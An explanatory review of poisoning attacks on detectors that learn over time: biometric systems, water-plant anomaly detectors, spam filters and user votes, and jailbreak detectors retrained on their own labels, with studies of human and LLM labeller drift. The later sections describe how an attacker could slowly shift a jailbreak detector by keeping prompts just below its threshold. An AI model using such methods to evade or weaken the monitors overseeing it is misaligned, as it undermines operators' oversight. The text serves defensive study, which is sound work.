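Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, attacked a simple system of this kind. Their attacker knew the victim's template and how the system updated it, and presented a series of faces that gradually moved the template from the victim's face towards the attacker's. The attacker could aim to log in as the victim or to lock the victim out. As with the centroid detector, each face only had to be close enough to the current template.

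In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) tested a more constrained attacker, who had no direct access to the system's data, did not know the victim's stored template, and had to present every image to the camera. The systems used deep neural networks to turn each face into a set of numbers. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew which network the system used, and in about 15% when the attacker had to practise on a different one.

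They also proposed a defence that checks the direction of successive updates. Hostile updates keep moving the template in the same direction, while changes in lighting, glasses and facial expression usually move it back and forth. The defence caught over 99% of attacks after two poisoned images. But its equal error rate, where the share of hostile updates it misses equals the share of harmless ones it flags, was 7% to 14%, which could mean many false alarms on a busy system.

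A handful of inputs can shift a template that summarises one person's face. A neural network that learns from a stream of many people's data is harder to shift, but it can fail in a different way. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied image classifiers that update after every batch of new examples. The attacker could see the model's current state and alter incoming batches.

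The attack has two phases. In the first, altered batches leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged but move its weights to a point where one more update will do great damage. In the second, a single "trigger" batch causes that update, and accuracy drops sharply. Experiments on two standard datasets of small images demonstrated this.

The attack on the network detector raised its false negative rate a little with every round, so regular testing with simulated floods might have revealed the trend. In Pang and colleagues' attack, accuracy looks normal until the last step, but the goal is to make the classifier generally unreliable, which operators would notice quickly. Someone who wants a moderation filter to accept one kind of scam needs it to work normally otherwise, and these experiments don't show that the same method would achieve that.

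### A water plant's detector that resisted poisoning

Gradual poisoning doesn't always work, even for an attacker who knows everything about the model. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested the attack on a neural network that monitors a water treatment plant.

The data came from a small working plant in Singapore, built for security research. They contain 51 sensor readings and machine states for every second of seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. In a typical attack, the attacker falsifies the reading of a water level sensor. If the sensor shows that a full tank is nearly empty, the control system keeps pumping and the tank overflows.

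The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Because it learns from normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones poorly. The detector raised an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeded 0.2, on a scale where 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest normal readings. The researchers retrained it after each poisoned sequence, using only sequences that had not triggered an alarm.

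Kravchik and Shabtai assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, its settings and the retraining schedule, but control of only the falsified sensor readings. They tried two methods. One moved step by step from an acceptable sequence towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever the detector flagged one. The other calculated how each change to the poison would affect the trained model. A poisoning attempt counted as a success only if the retrained model failed to flag the attack and raised no false alarms on normal data.

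At full size, all ten relevant attacks failed. Many of them involved extreme values, such as a falsified level of 1.8 on a scale where 1 was the highest reading in training. Kravchik and Shabtai then scaled the attacks down, and four succeeded. One of the four needed no poison because the reduced attack was too small to trigger the alarm, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Giving the detector two more related sensors stopped the poisoning for the other three.

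They suggested that physical data are hard to poison because the sensor readings constrain one another. If a tank's level rises, water must be flowing in, and a model that has learned this relation can't easily be trained to treat one without the other as normal. The network's small size may also have made it harder to poison, since it had few parameters with which to learn an exception.

### Why a later study found the opposite

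A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested the same type of detector on data from the same plant, and most of the attacks succeeded. The attacker again had full knowledge, and the experiment again retrained the model after each step. The main changes concerned the attacks themselves:

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
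|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as the plant recorded them | Seven of the same ten, re-created on normal data |
| True readings during the attack | Unknown | Known |
| Falsified values | Often far outside the normal range | Changed by at most the width of the normal range |
| Result | None succeeded at full size | All seven succeeded in the easiest setting, six in the hardest |

The plant's records contain only the falsified readings, so in the first study the attacker had to guess a starting point. In the second, the researchers applied similar changes to normal data, where they knew the true values. This is arguably fairer to the attacker, because someone who controls a real sensor can see what it measures. But it also made the targets less extreme, and the three attacks they left out had the largest falsified values in the first study.

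The extra sensors don't explain the difference, because two of the attacks that failed in 2020 when the detector monitored four related sensors succeeded in 2021 with the same four. The researchers also changed how they trained the network and scaled the data, and they didn't test these changes separately in either paper. Most likely, gradual poisoning can make this detector accept a false reading of moderate size, but not one far outside the range of its training data. That would fit the results for centroid detectors, where the distance to the target largely determines whether an attack can succeed.

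The table's last row shows results for the step-by-step method against detectors that examined different numbers of consecutive readings together. The attacker needed 1 to 11 poisoned sequences when the detector examined two readings. When it examined 30, one attack failed and the others needed 5 to 39. Lower thresholds also made poisoning harder, and a threshold of 0.05 still caused no false alarms on the plant's data. Kravchik and colleagues then combined a detector that examined 2 readings with one that examined 22, so poisoned sequences had to get past both. On artificial data, an attack that needed 8 poisoned sequences against the first detector and 5 against the second needed 62 against the pair.

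### When the plant reacts and the attacker knows less

Both studies used recorded data, in which a false reading has no effect on the plant. In a running plant, the control system responds to the false reading, which changes the other sensors' readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore tried the step-by-step method on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

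This was much harder to arrange because poisoned readings could shut the plant down before the real attack began, and the same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it started. The researchers had to train two additional models, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict whether it would shut down. With these models, all four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. Three triggered no alarms, and the fourth triggered alarms only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

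They also tested attackers who knew less about the defender, this time using artificial data. Poison calculated for one training method still worked in 28% to 40% of cases when the defender used another. But when the defender used a different type of neural network, the poison failed in all 70 settings. It reduced the second network's reconstruction errors by a similar amount, but not by enough to hide the attack.

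The attackers in these three studies could also test each poisoned sequence on a copy of the detector, retrain the copy, and keep only what worked. An attacker who sends messages to a company's moderation filter usually can't do this unless the company has published the model and its training data, or the attacker can build a close imitation.

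## What spam filters showed about learning from users' mail and reports

Spammers attack filters in daily use without access to their internals, whereas in the experiments on water plants and networks, researchers acted as the attackers and many of them could inspect the detector. Public archives of spam go back to 1998, which probably makes them the longest public record of adversaries facing filters that keep changing.

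Filters that learn from mail became popular after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published the essay "A Plan for Spam". A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers had begun to write messages specifically to get past such filters. The tricks weren't working yet, and Graham's own filter still had a filtering rate above 99.7%. But Blosser and Josephsen (2004) wrote in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* that these filters had fallen out of favour, partly because of weaknesses "real and imagined". Zdziarski (2008) complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that machine learning had degenerated into a cat and mouse game, which filter developers thought they had avoided.

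### How a Bayesian filter scores a word

A Bayesian filter learns from messages that someone has already marked as spam or legitimate. It splits each message into words and other features, such as parts of the header, and counts how often each one occurs in the two kinds of mail. SpamBayes, a free filter that Nelson and colleagues studied, gives a word w the score

score(w) = (share of spam with w) / (share of spam with w + share of legitimate mail with w).

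A score near 1 suggests spam, and one near 0 suggests legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail scores 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value so that they don't depend on a single message.

SpamBayes scores a message by taking the word scores farthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and combining them into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if that number is 0.15 or below, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

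Suppose a filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. In the first scenario, "invoice" appears in 100 of the legitimate messages and 10 of the spam. A spammer adds the word to 50 messages a week, and the filter trains on them as spam. In the second, "casino" appears in 100 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones, and the spammer gets 50 messages a week containing the word into the training data as legitimate mail. Both scenarios assume no other mail arrives and leave out the adjustment for rare words.

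| Week | Score of "invoice", in messages labelled spam | Score of "casino", in messages labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The "invoice" attack causes false positives and needs no wrong labels, because the spammer's messages are spam. The "casino" attack causes false negatives, but it works only if a person or the filter itself labels spam as legitimate. In both attacks, each week's messages change the score less than the previous week's, much as each new point has less effect on a centroid detector that keeps all its data. "Invoice" could never score above 0.91 while 10% of legitimate mail contains it, however much spam arrived.

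### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

Spammers soon began to pad their messages with innocent words, a practice known as Bayesian poisoning. Filter makers disagreed about whether it worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched the kind of filter they offered. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said it worked, while Process Software and Paul Graham, who had Bayesian filters, said it didn't. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, as a developer of the Bayesian filter POPFile.

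Graham made a good argument that a spammer can outweigh a word like "Viagra" only with words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms from work. These words differ from person to person, and the spammer has no obvious way to learn them.

Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile in 2004. One added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The other added random words and a remote image, which let the sender detect whether a message had arrived. The sender used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on the words that had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this filter had identified a small set of words that could get spam through. The attack requires sending a lot of mail to one inbox, and it fails if the email program blocks remote images.

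Strictly speaking, both attacks were evasion. In the successful one, the attacker had to train their own filter but didn't need to change the victim's. Graham's argument also depends on every user having a personal filter. If a provider runs one filter for everybody, a spammer can open an account there, find the words that get spam past the filter, and use them on all the other customers.

Graham-Cumming reviewed other early evidence, much of which also concerned evasion. In 2004 Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words, but this failed against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which Bayesian filters use heavily. A year later, Lowd and Meek found that adding random words was useless but adding words typical of legitimate mail worked. Retraining the filter stopped all their attacks, even when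 the new training data was poisoned.

A drawback of retraining is that it may teach the filter that the padding words indicate spam, as with "invoice" in the table. Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Its precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming then tried an attack closer to slow drift, on a filter that used self-labelling and retrained after every message. The attack messages had headers from real spam, so the filter always recognised them as spam, and each body was one random eight-letter word. Such messages increase the total amount of spam on file without adding to the count of any real spam word. If 10% of real spam contains "casino" and 100 attack messages arrive for every real spam message, only about 0.1% of the spam on file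 contains the word.

The test used 10,075 real messages, of which 3,417 were spam. The filter caught 99.80% of the spam without the attack and just under 97% with 341,700 fakes. The attack needed almost 3,400 extra messages for each of the 101 spam messages it got delivered. It also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail, so an operator who watched only for false positives would have seen an improvement. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable", which seems fair for the attacks tested by then.

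### How spam changed

Spam also changed for reasons that had nothing to do with filters. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, combined one person's archive of spam from 2002 with another's legitimate mail and found that the weekly share of spam varied from about 67% to 99%. Some words, such as "free" and "click", kept coming back, while others arrived in bursts. "Nigeria" and "lagos" peaked in one week with a wave of bank account scams, and "christmas" appeared late in the year. In April 2003 a huge campaign advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", then quickly died down.

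At the same time, spammers were putting punctuation and invisible formatting codes inside words so that filters wouldn't recognise the words. A filter's training data therefore contained both ordinary changes in what people were selling and attempts to evade the filter.

In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb measured the second kind of change with SpamAssassin, a free filter whose hand-written rules each detect one trick in how a message is put together. Of 495 tricks, 236 had died out by the end of the study, 64 had survived, and 195 followed no simple pattern. Irwin and Friedman report these results in *Spam Construction Trends* and repeat the study with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. In the repeat, 51% of the tricks died out, close to the original 48%, but 31% survived, compared with 13% in the original. Irwin and Friedman used a newer version of SpamAssassin and had to devise their own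 method for sorting the tricks, because Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. Each release's new rules became less effective after its release date, except those in the newest release, which spammers had hardly had time to react to. Most spamming tricks became rarer after a release began to detect them.

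The timing doesn't always fit this pattern. Spammers began hiding words with formatting codes less often in late 2003, months before the release that introduced rules to detect it. After an initial drop, illegal characters in subject lines became more common even though SpamAssassin could detect them. Even in 2010, the newest release was the best match for only about 60% of spam. Some senders adapted quickly, while others were apparently still using old bulk-mail software. Calais Guerra and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 2,500 messages, which concluded that spam changes slowly.

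These archives give good evidence that spammers respond to filters, but they contain the spam and not the mail used to train filters, so they can't show how often spammers tried to change a filter rather than get around it.

### When a correct report does the damage

Users can help poison a filter without making any mistake. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited the fact that POPFile counted every repetition of a word, whereas SpamBayes counts a word once per message. They took a spam message that a user's POPFile filter had caught and added the word "one" 1,000 times. The filter treated "one" as almost neutral, with a 54% probability of indicating legitimate mail, but the thousand repetitions outweighed everything else in the message and it got through.

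A user who sees such a message in the inbox will mark it as spam. POPFile then adds 1,000 to the spam count of an ordinary word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", and corrected the filter each time it let one through. Afterwards POPFile classified a short, friendly email containing those words as spam, although it had previously rated the email as almost certainly legitimate.

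They had chosen the words to match that email, so the test doesn't show how much ordinary mail a less informed spammer could get blocked. Limiting how often a word counts in one message would prevent the attack. Still, the user correctly marked the missed message as spam, and learning from that correction made the filter block legitimate mail.

### The SpamBayes experiment

Nelson and colleagues studied a single spam filter that an organisation trains on all its users' mail, for example once a week. They assumed that the attacker had no control over labels and that every attack message went into training as spam. The attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers.

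The researchers used a public collection of 92,189 emails, made up of mail from the energy company Enron and added spam. In the main test, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these emails, half of them spam, then trained it again with attack messages added. They compared how the two versions handled legitimate mail that neither had seen.

Each attack message contained a whole dictionary. SpamBayes scores words separately, so one message can raise the scores of tens of thousands of words. The scores of rare words are easiest to raise. If a word occurs in 1% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of spam, 101 attack messages raise its score from 0.09 to 0.68. The same messages raise the score of a word found in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam only from 0.09 to 0.23.

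The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages after training on mail that included 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. This version of the attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real mail. The attack had little effect on how the filter handled spam.

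The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When Nelson and colleagues used 204 attack messages, those messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who checked message sizes would almost certainly have noticed them.

Another version targeted one email. A company bidding for a contract might send spam full of a competitor's name and products, so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, with 300 attack messages and 5,000 ordinary ones. (The paper gives the attack's size as 16% of the original mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases.

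They also tested two defences. Measuring each message's effect before training on it caught all the dictionary messages but couldn't pick out the targeted ones. Adjusting the thresholds to suit the new scores kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but SpamBayes then marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the mail.

The experiment took place in a laboratory, and the attack messages arrived in one batch. The batch probably matters less for SpamBayes than it would for other detectors, because SpamBayes adds up counts. If it keeps all its mail, ten attack messages a week for ten weeks have almost the same effect as a hundred at once. But the experiment raised false positives, and someone who wants a filter to accept harmful messages usually needs attack messages labelled as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues noted that such messages might be more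 powerful, but they didn't test them.

### False votes on real mail services

Users' reports can supply those labels. By 2007 Microsoft's Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message sent to them was spam. Hotmail chose which messages they labeled, whereas a "not spam" button lets any user choose, including a spammer with an account.

SpamOrHam, a volunteer project whose website let the public sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, made visitors prove that they were human at least once every ten emails. According to Virus Bulletin (2006), it also discarded forged votes and recorded the addresses they came from, and its logs contained some possible attempts at subversion.

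The abuse was much larger on commercial services. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues analysed four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers were using bots to control accounts they had broken into and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers' computers send for longer before the provider blocked them. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike and found 1.1 million that were probably taking part, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

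Votes like these are powerful because most people never vote. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 100,000 accounts, of which the spammer controls 1,000. If all of the spammer's accounts vote "not spam" and 0.5% of the other users report the message as spam, the spammer casts 1,000 of the 1,495 votes, or 67% of the labels, with 1% of the accounts. The attacker's share ν in the centroid model therefore has to be measured on the labels, because a count of users or messages could understate it badly.

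Google has described similar attacks on Gmail. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The account is strong evidence that spammers try to poison a major filter, but it omits the number of reports and whether any attempt changed what Gmail accepted, so it is weak evidence about how well such attacks work.

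People also use reports to get harmless things blocked or penalised. Bursztein gives the example of users of the forum 4chan, who in 2017 left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Another example is a black-market post about how to "use Google" against a competitor. Bursztein advises services to check whether reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence, and never to let reports trigger a penalty directly. Services also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from fake votes paid for them, because attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to hide their involvement.

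*AI Integrity* describes the "thumbs up" manipulation of chatbots as a possible attack and does not report an actual case, so the experience of mail services remains better evidence of what attackers do in practice.

### Mutated files on VirusTotal

VirusTotal lets anyone upload a file and see how dozens of security products classify it, and security companies use the uploaded files in their own work. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The uploader had made them from one original file with a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code.

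*added VirusTotal case-study*, an early text of the ATLAS entry, reports that most of the variants didn't run, yet several security companies began to classify them as this ransomware. It concludes that the variants poisoned the data from which machine learning models learn to recognise the family. The false labels are well documented, but the published description doesn't measure whether any product became worse at catching the real ransomware. Calling broken files ransomware is a false positive, but a fairly harmless one unless it also distorts what the products learn.

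None of these cases is a documented slow drift attack on a filter in use. The VirusTotal uploads came in a burst, and the campaigns against Gmail apparently did too. The votes that Ramachandran and colleagues studied continued for months, but spammers cast them to keep their current spam getting through, and nothing suggests that they planned the votes as small steps across several retraining rounds. However, Google noticed masses of reports and McAfee noticed a sudden rise in one kind of file. An attacker who avoided such peaks would have been much less likely to be noticed and written about.

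## Jailbreak detectors and moderation models that help label their own training data

Recipients may report spam that a filter misses, but usually the only person who sees a jailbreak detector's miss is the one who wanted the answer, and that person has no reason to report it. The operator has to find the detector's misses some other way, and checking the prompts it flagged takes much less work than searching through all the ones it accepted.

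### When people check only what the filter flags

Most filters flag a small part of the traffic, so an operator can have people review that part. Reviewers then correct the filter when it flags harmless inputs, but not when it accepts harmful ones, because nobody reviews the inputs it accepts.

Learning theorists call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to Helmbold and colleagues, who in 1992 imagined someone in a packing plant learning to recognise rotten apples by sight. The learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so a learner who never tastes apples of a certain appearance will never correct a wrong belief about them.

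*Apple Tasting* (2023) formalizes the problem with a learner that predicts 0 or 1 for each input and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a filter, predicting 1 means flagging the input for review. The learner succeeds if its regret, the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule, grows more slowly than the number of inputs. To achieve this, it generally has to predict 1 occasionally for inputs it expects to be 0, so that it can see their labels. A moderation team can do the equivalent by reviewing some of the inputs that the filter accepted.

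Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter wrongly flags 100 harmless prompts, and staff review everything it flags:

| False negative rate | Harmful prompts that reviewers see | Harmful share of flagged prompts | Harmful prompts accepted | Expected harmful prompts in a random 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 90% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 800 | 89% | 200 | 2 |
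| 40% | 600 | 86% | 400 | 4 |

As the filter gets worse, reviewers see fewer harmful prompts, so abuse can appear to have declined. The share of flagged prompts that are harmful hardly changes. A random sample of accepted prompts would show the trend, but even when the filter misses 40% of harmful prompts, 1,000 reviews would find only about four.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner records a star wherever it predicted 0 and saw no label. The adversary's records have no such gaps. Similarly, someone whose jailbreak gets a useful answer knows that the detector missed it, while the operator has no label for it. Leaving that label blank would be fairly safe, but a retraining system may instead enter "harmless", as the forum in the watch example did with every unreported post.

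### Self-labelling on ten months of jailbreaks

Self-labelling uses the filter's own decisions as the missing labels. It costs almost nothing, but the filter's mistakes go into the next training set as if they were correct, and testing on the same labels won't reveal them.

Piet and colleagues tried this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers found 76 suitable jailbreaks in archived copies of the site and drew ten for each day, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. They took another 900 from online forums and prompt-sharing sites after checking the labels by hand. Most of these jailbreaks were templates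 that work with any harmful request, so they gave each one a different request.

The detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the first month of data with human labels. The experiment compared three approaches. One left the detector unchanged. Another retrained it every week on all the data so far, with correct labels for every prompt. The third also retrained it every week, but each week's version labelled the next week's prompts.

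At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks, and both retrained detectors caught 99.7%. Weekly self-labelling reduced missed jailbreaks from 42 per thousand to 3, without any new human labels. In the last month, the unchanged detector caught 94.5%, and the self-labelled one still caught 99.7%, even when retrained only once a month.

The results are impressive, and the main comparison is fairly reliable because the researchers repeated it with ten different random seeds. But the data made self-labelling easier than it would be on a real service. About three quarters of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates, so a template the detector had learned would appear again many times. Jailbreaks also made up about a sixth of the data, a much larger share than on a real service.

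### When self-labelling did not help

Self-labelling was much less successful when the researchers changed the set-up. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Set-up | No retraining | Self-labelling | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial data, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
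| One week of initial data, retrained monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| Frozen base model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

Retraining on correct labels brought the detector to at least 99.7% in every case the researchers tried. The new prompts therefore contained what the detector needed to learn, so the wrong labels must explain most of the difference.

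With only one week of initial data, the self-labelled detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The comparison also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-labelling scored 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for no retraining. Monthly retraining scored 95.6%, barely better than no retraining. A detector that starts out weaker makes more labelling errors, and a longer interval gives the jailbreaks more time to change before the detector is retrained.

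Training only on the most uncertain prompts is a common way to save money on human labelling, because people label only the hardest cases. But a detector that labels its own training data is most likely to mislabel those prompts. Training on the most uncertain tenth of the data reduced the detection rate further, to 96.8%.

In the frozen set-up, the researchers trained only a small classification layer on top of an unchanged language model, which takes less compute. This gave the best result in the table with correct labels, but did slightly worse than no retraining with self-labelling.

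Most of these experiments ran only once, and the unchanged detector's result in the main comparison had a margin of error of about two points, so differences as small as 98.0% against 97.8% may be noise. The data are better evidence that self-labelling brought little or no benefit in these cases than that it did harm.

### Why slow drift helped here

Piet and colleagues explain the main result by how slowly jailbreaks changed. New ones resembled old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly and learn from them before the next change. The researchers assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to get around it. The data fit that assumption, since people wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 to get past chatbots' own safety training and couldn't have been reacting to this detector.

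Suppose a detector flags everything that scores 0.5 or more, and a new variant of a familiar jailbreak scores 0.8. The detector labels the variant harmful, and retraining on that label raises the scores of similar prompts. The next variant may then score 0.8 as well, so the detector adapts as the jailbreaks change.

An attacker who knows about the retraining would instead keep each prompt just below the threshold, as the seller in the watch example did, so that the detector learns to treat it as harmless. Slow natural drift helped self-labelling because the labels stayed right. The attacker's weekly changes can be just as small, but each one makes the next label more likely to be wrong.

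The 99.7% figure is therefore good evidence that self-labelling can keep up with users who share and adapt jailbreaks, but it provides almost no evidence about users who are trying to influence the next version of the detector.

### A monitor that judges effects

Piet and colleagues also built a separate monitor that examines what a prompt does and needs no training on traffic. It starts with prompts that led the chatbot to give answers OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful. A language model separates the reusable jailbreak from the particular request. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten known harmful requests, each from a different category, and sends the resulting prompts to a small chatbot. If the answers fall into at least five categories of harm, the monitor counts the original prompt as a jailbreak.

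The researchers decided against using their own detector for the initial selection, because the jailbreaks it missed would then never reach the monitor. Selecting by the chatbot's answers avoids this bias, although the monitor still depends on the moderation service to recognise harmful answers.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-labelled detector did better on the same data. But on two automated attack methods that were absent from the data, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that produced harmful answers, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor also caught about three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the detector had missed on the main data.

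The monitor doesn't learn from traffic, so nobody can shift its standard by sending it prompts. But it relies on several outside models, and a change to one of them could alter its verdicts. Its false positive rate is also too high for it to relabel training data unsupervised. Piet and colleagues suggest using it instead to flag possible new jailbreaks for analysts.

### Human standards also shift

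Analysts can correct a filter's labels, but their standards may change with the material they see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

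People's judgments still shifted when they were told that blue dots would become rarer, asked to be consistent, or paid for being consistent. People showed the same effect when they judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. Judging proposals is the closest of these tasks to moderation, because it involved reading a text and applying a standard. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

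If moderators behave the same way, they will label more borderline posts as harmful when harmful posts become rare, and accept more of them when harmful posts are common. Reviewers who see only flagged posts, most of which are harmful, may therefore be more lenient than colleagues who check a random sample of accepted posts. An attacker might also shift the reviewers' standard by changing the mix of posts in the review queue, though none of these studies tested moderators or attackers.

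Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online and reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who got no feedback again called more of the ambiguous dots blue, but those who were told after each answer whether it was right called fewer of them blue. Perhaps people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more careful.

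The second pattern agrees with older research on rare targets. In a simulated airport baggage check that Lyu and colleagues cite, people missed considerably more weapons when the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%.

Experts seem to shift in the same direction as novices. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, though the effect was smaller for professionals. Without feedback, neither group changed much. The paper also cites studies in which people became more reluctant to report targets without feedback because they knew that targets were rare.

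Moderators probably get feedback on only some of their decisions and have a rough idea of how rare harm is, so it's hard to predict which way their standards would move. But a team can't assume that this year's labels follow the same standard as last year's just because the written policy hasn't changed.

### Language models as labellers

A company can also have a language model label the data, which is cheaper and can apply the same instructions to every input. But the provider may replace the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on AI peer review, notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. A filter that retrains every week could easily have several different labellers within a year.

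Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how such a replacement changes scores by having older and newer versions of three open models grade the same machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain on the larger set. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each.

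These were research proposals, and the Mistral model didn't collapse in this way when it reviewed code. A moderation team therefore can't use the results to predict how its own labeller will change, but they suggest that it should compare the old and new versions on its own material before the new one labels anything. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes monitoring the labeller continuously with a fixed set of human-labelled items, because a silent update to the labeller can otherwise look like a change in the system it is judging.

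The same problem affects older moderation services. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that toxicity scores from the Perspective API varied enough between evaluation periods to change how models ranked.

Labels can also change while the model stays the same. To save money, companies often put many items into one prompt and ask the model to judge each one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this on 2,000 social media comments with five fairly small open models. Regrouping the comments into different random batches of 25 changed 13% to 16% of the models' decisions about which comments were harmful. Minor prompt edits, such as rewording the instructions, changed at most 6.5%.

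An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this. One model, Gemma-4, flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches. Yet by the usual measure, its scores separated harmful from harmless comments slightly better in batches. If a team switched to batches to save money, its training data could suddenly contain far fewer examples labeled harmful, even though users' posts hadn't changed.

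A model's earlier verdicts can also affect its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models a series of items in one conversation, where 90% of the earlier answers were the same, either "yes" or "no". On average, this moved the models about five percentage points towards the more common answer, and five earlier items had as much effect as fifty. A run of acceptable posts might therefore make a model slightly more likely to accept the next one. But the effect was weak for content moderation, where the evidence is compatible with almost no effect.

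Both papers recommend judging items separately, at least when they are ambiguous. Xie and Alanwar point out that the provider can store the shared instructions and reuse them, which recovers most of the savings from batching. Separate prompts also prevent one user's post from affecting the label on another's. Neither paper tested whether an attacker could cause this deliberately.

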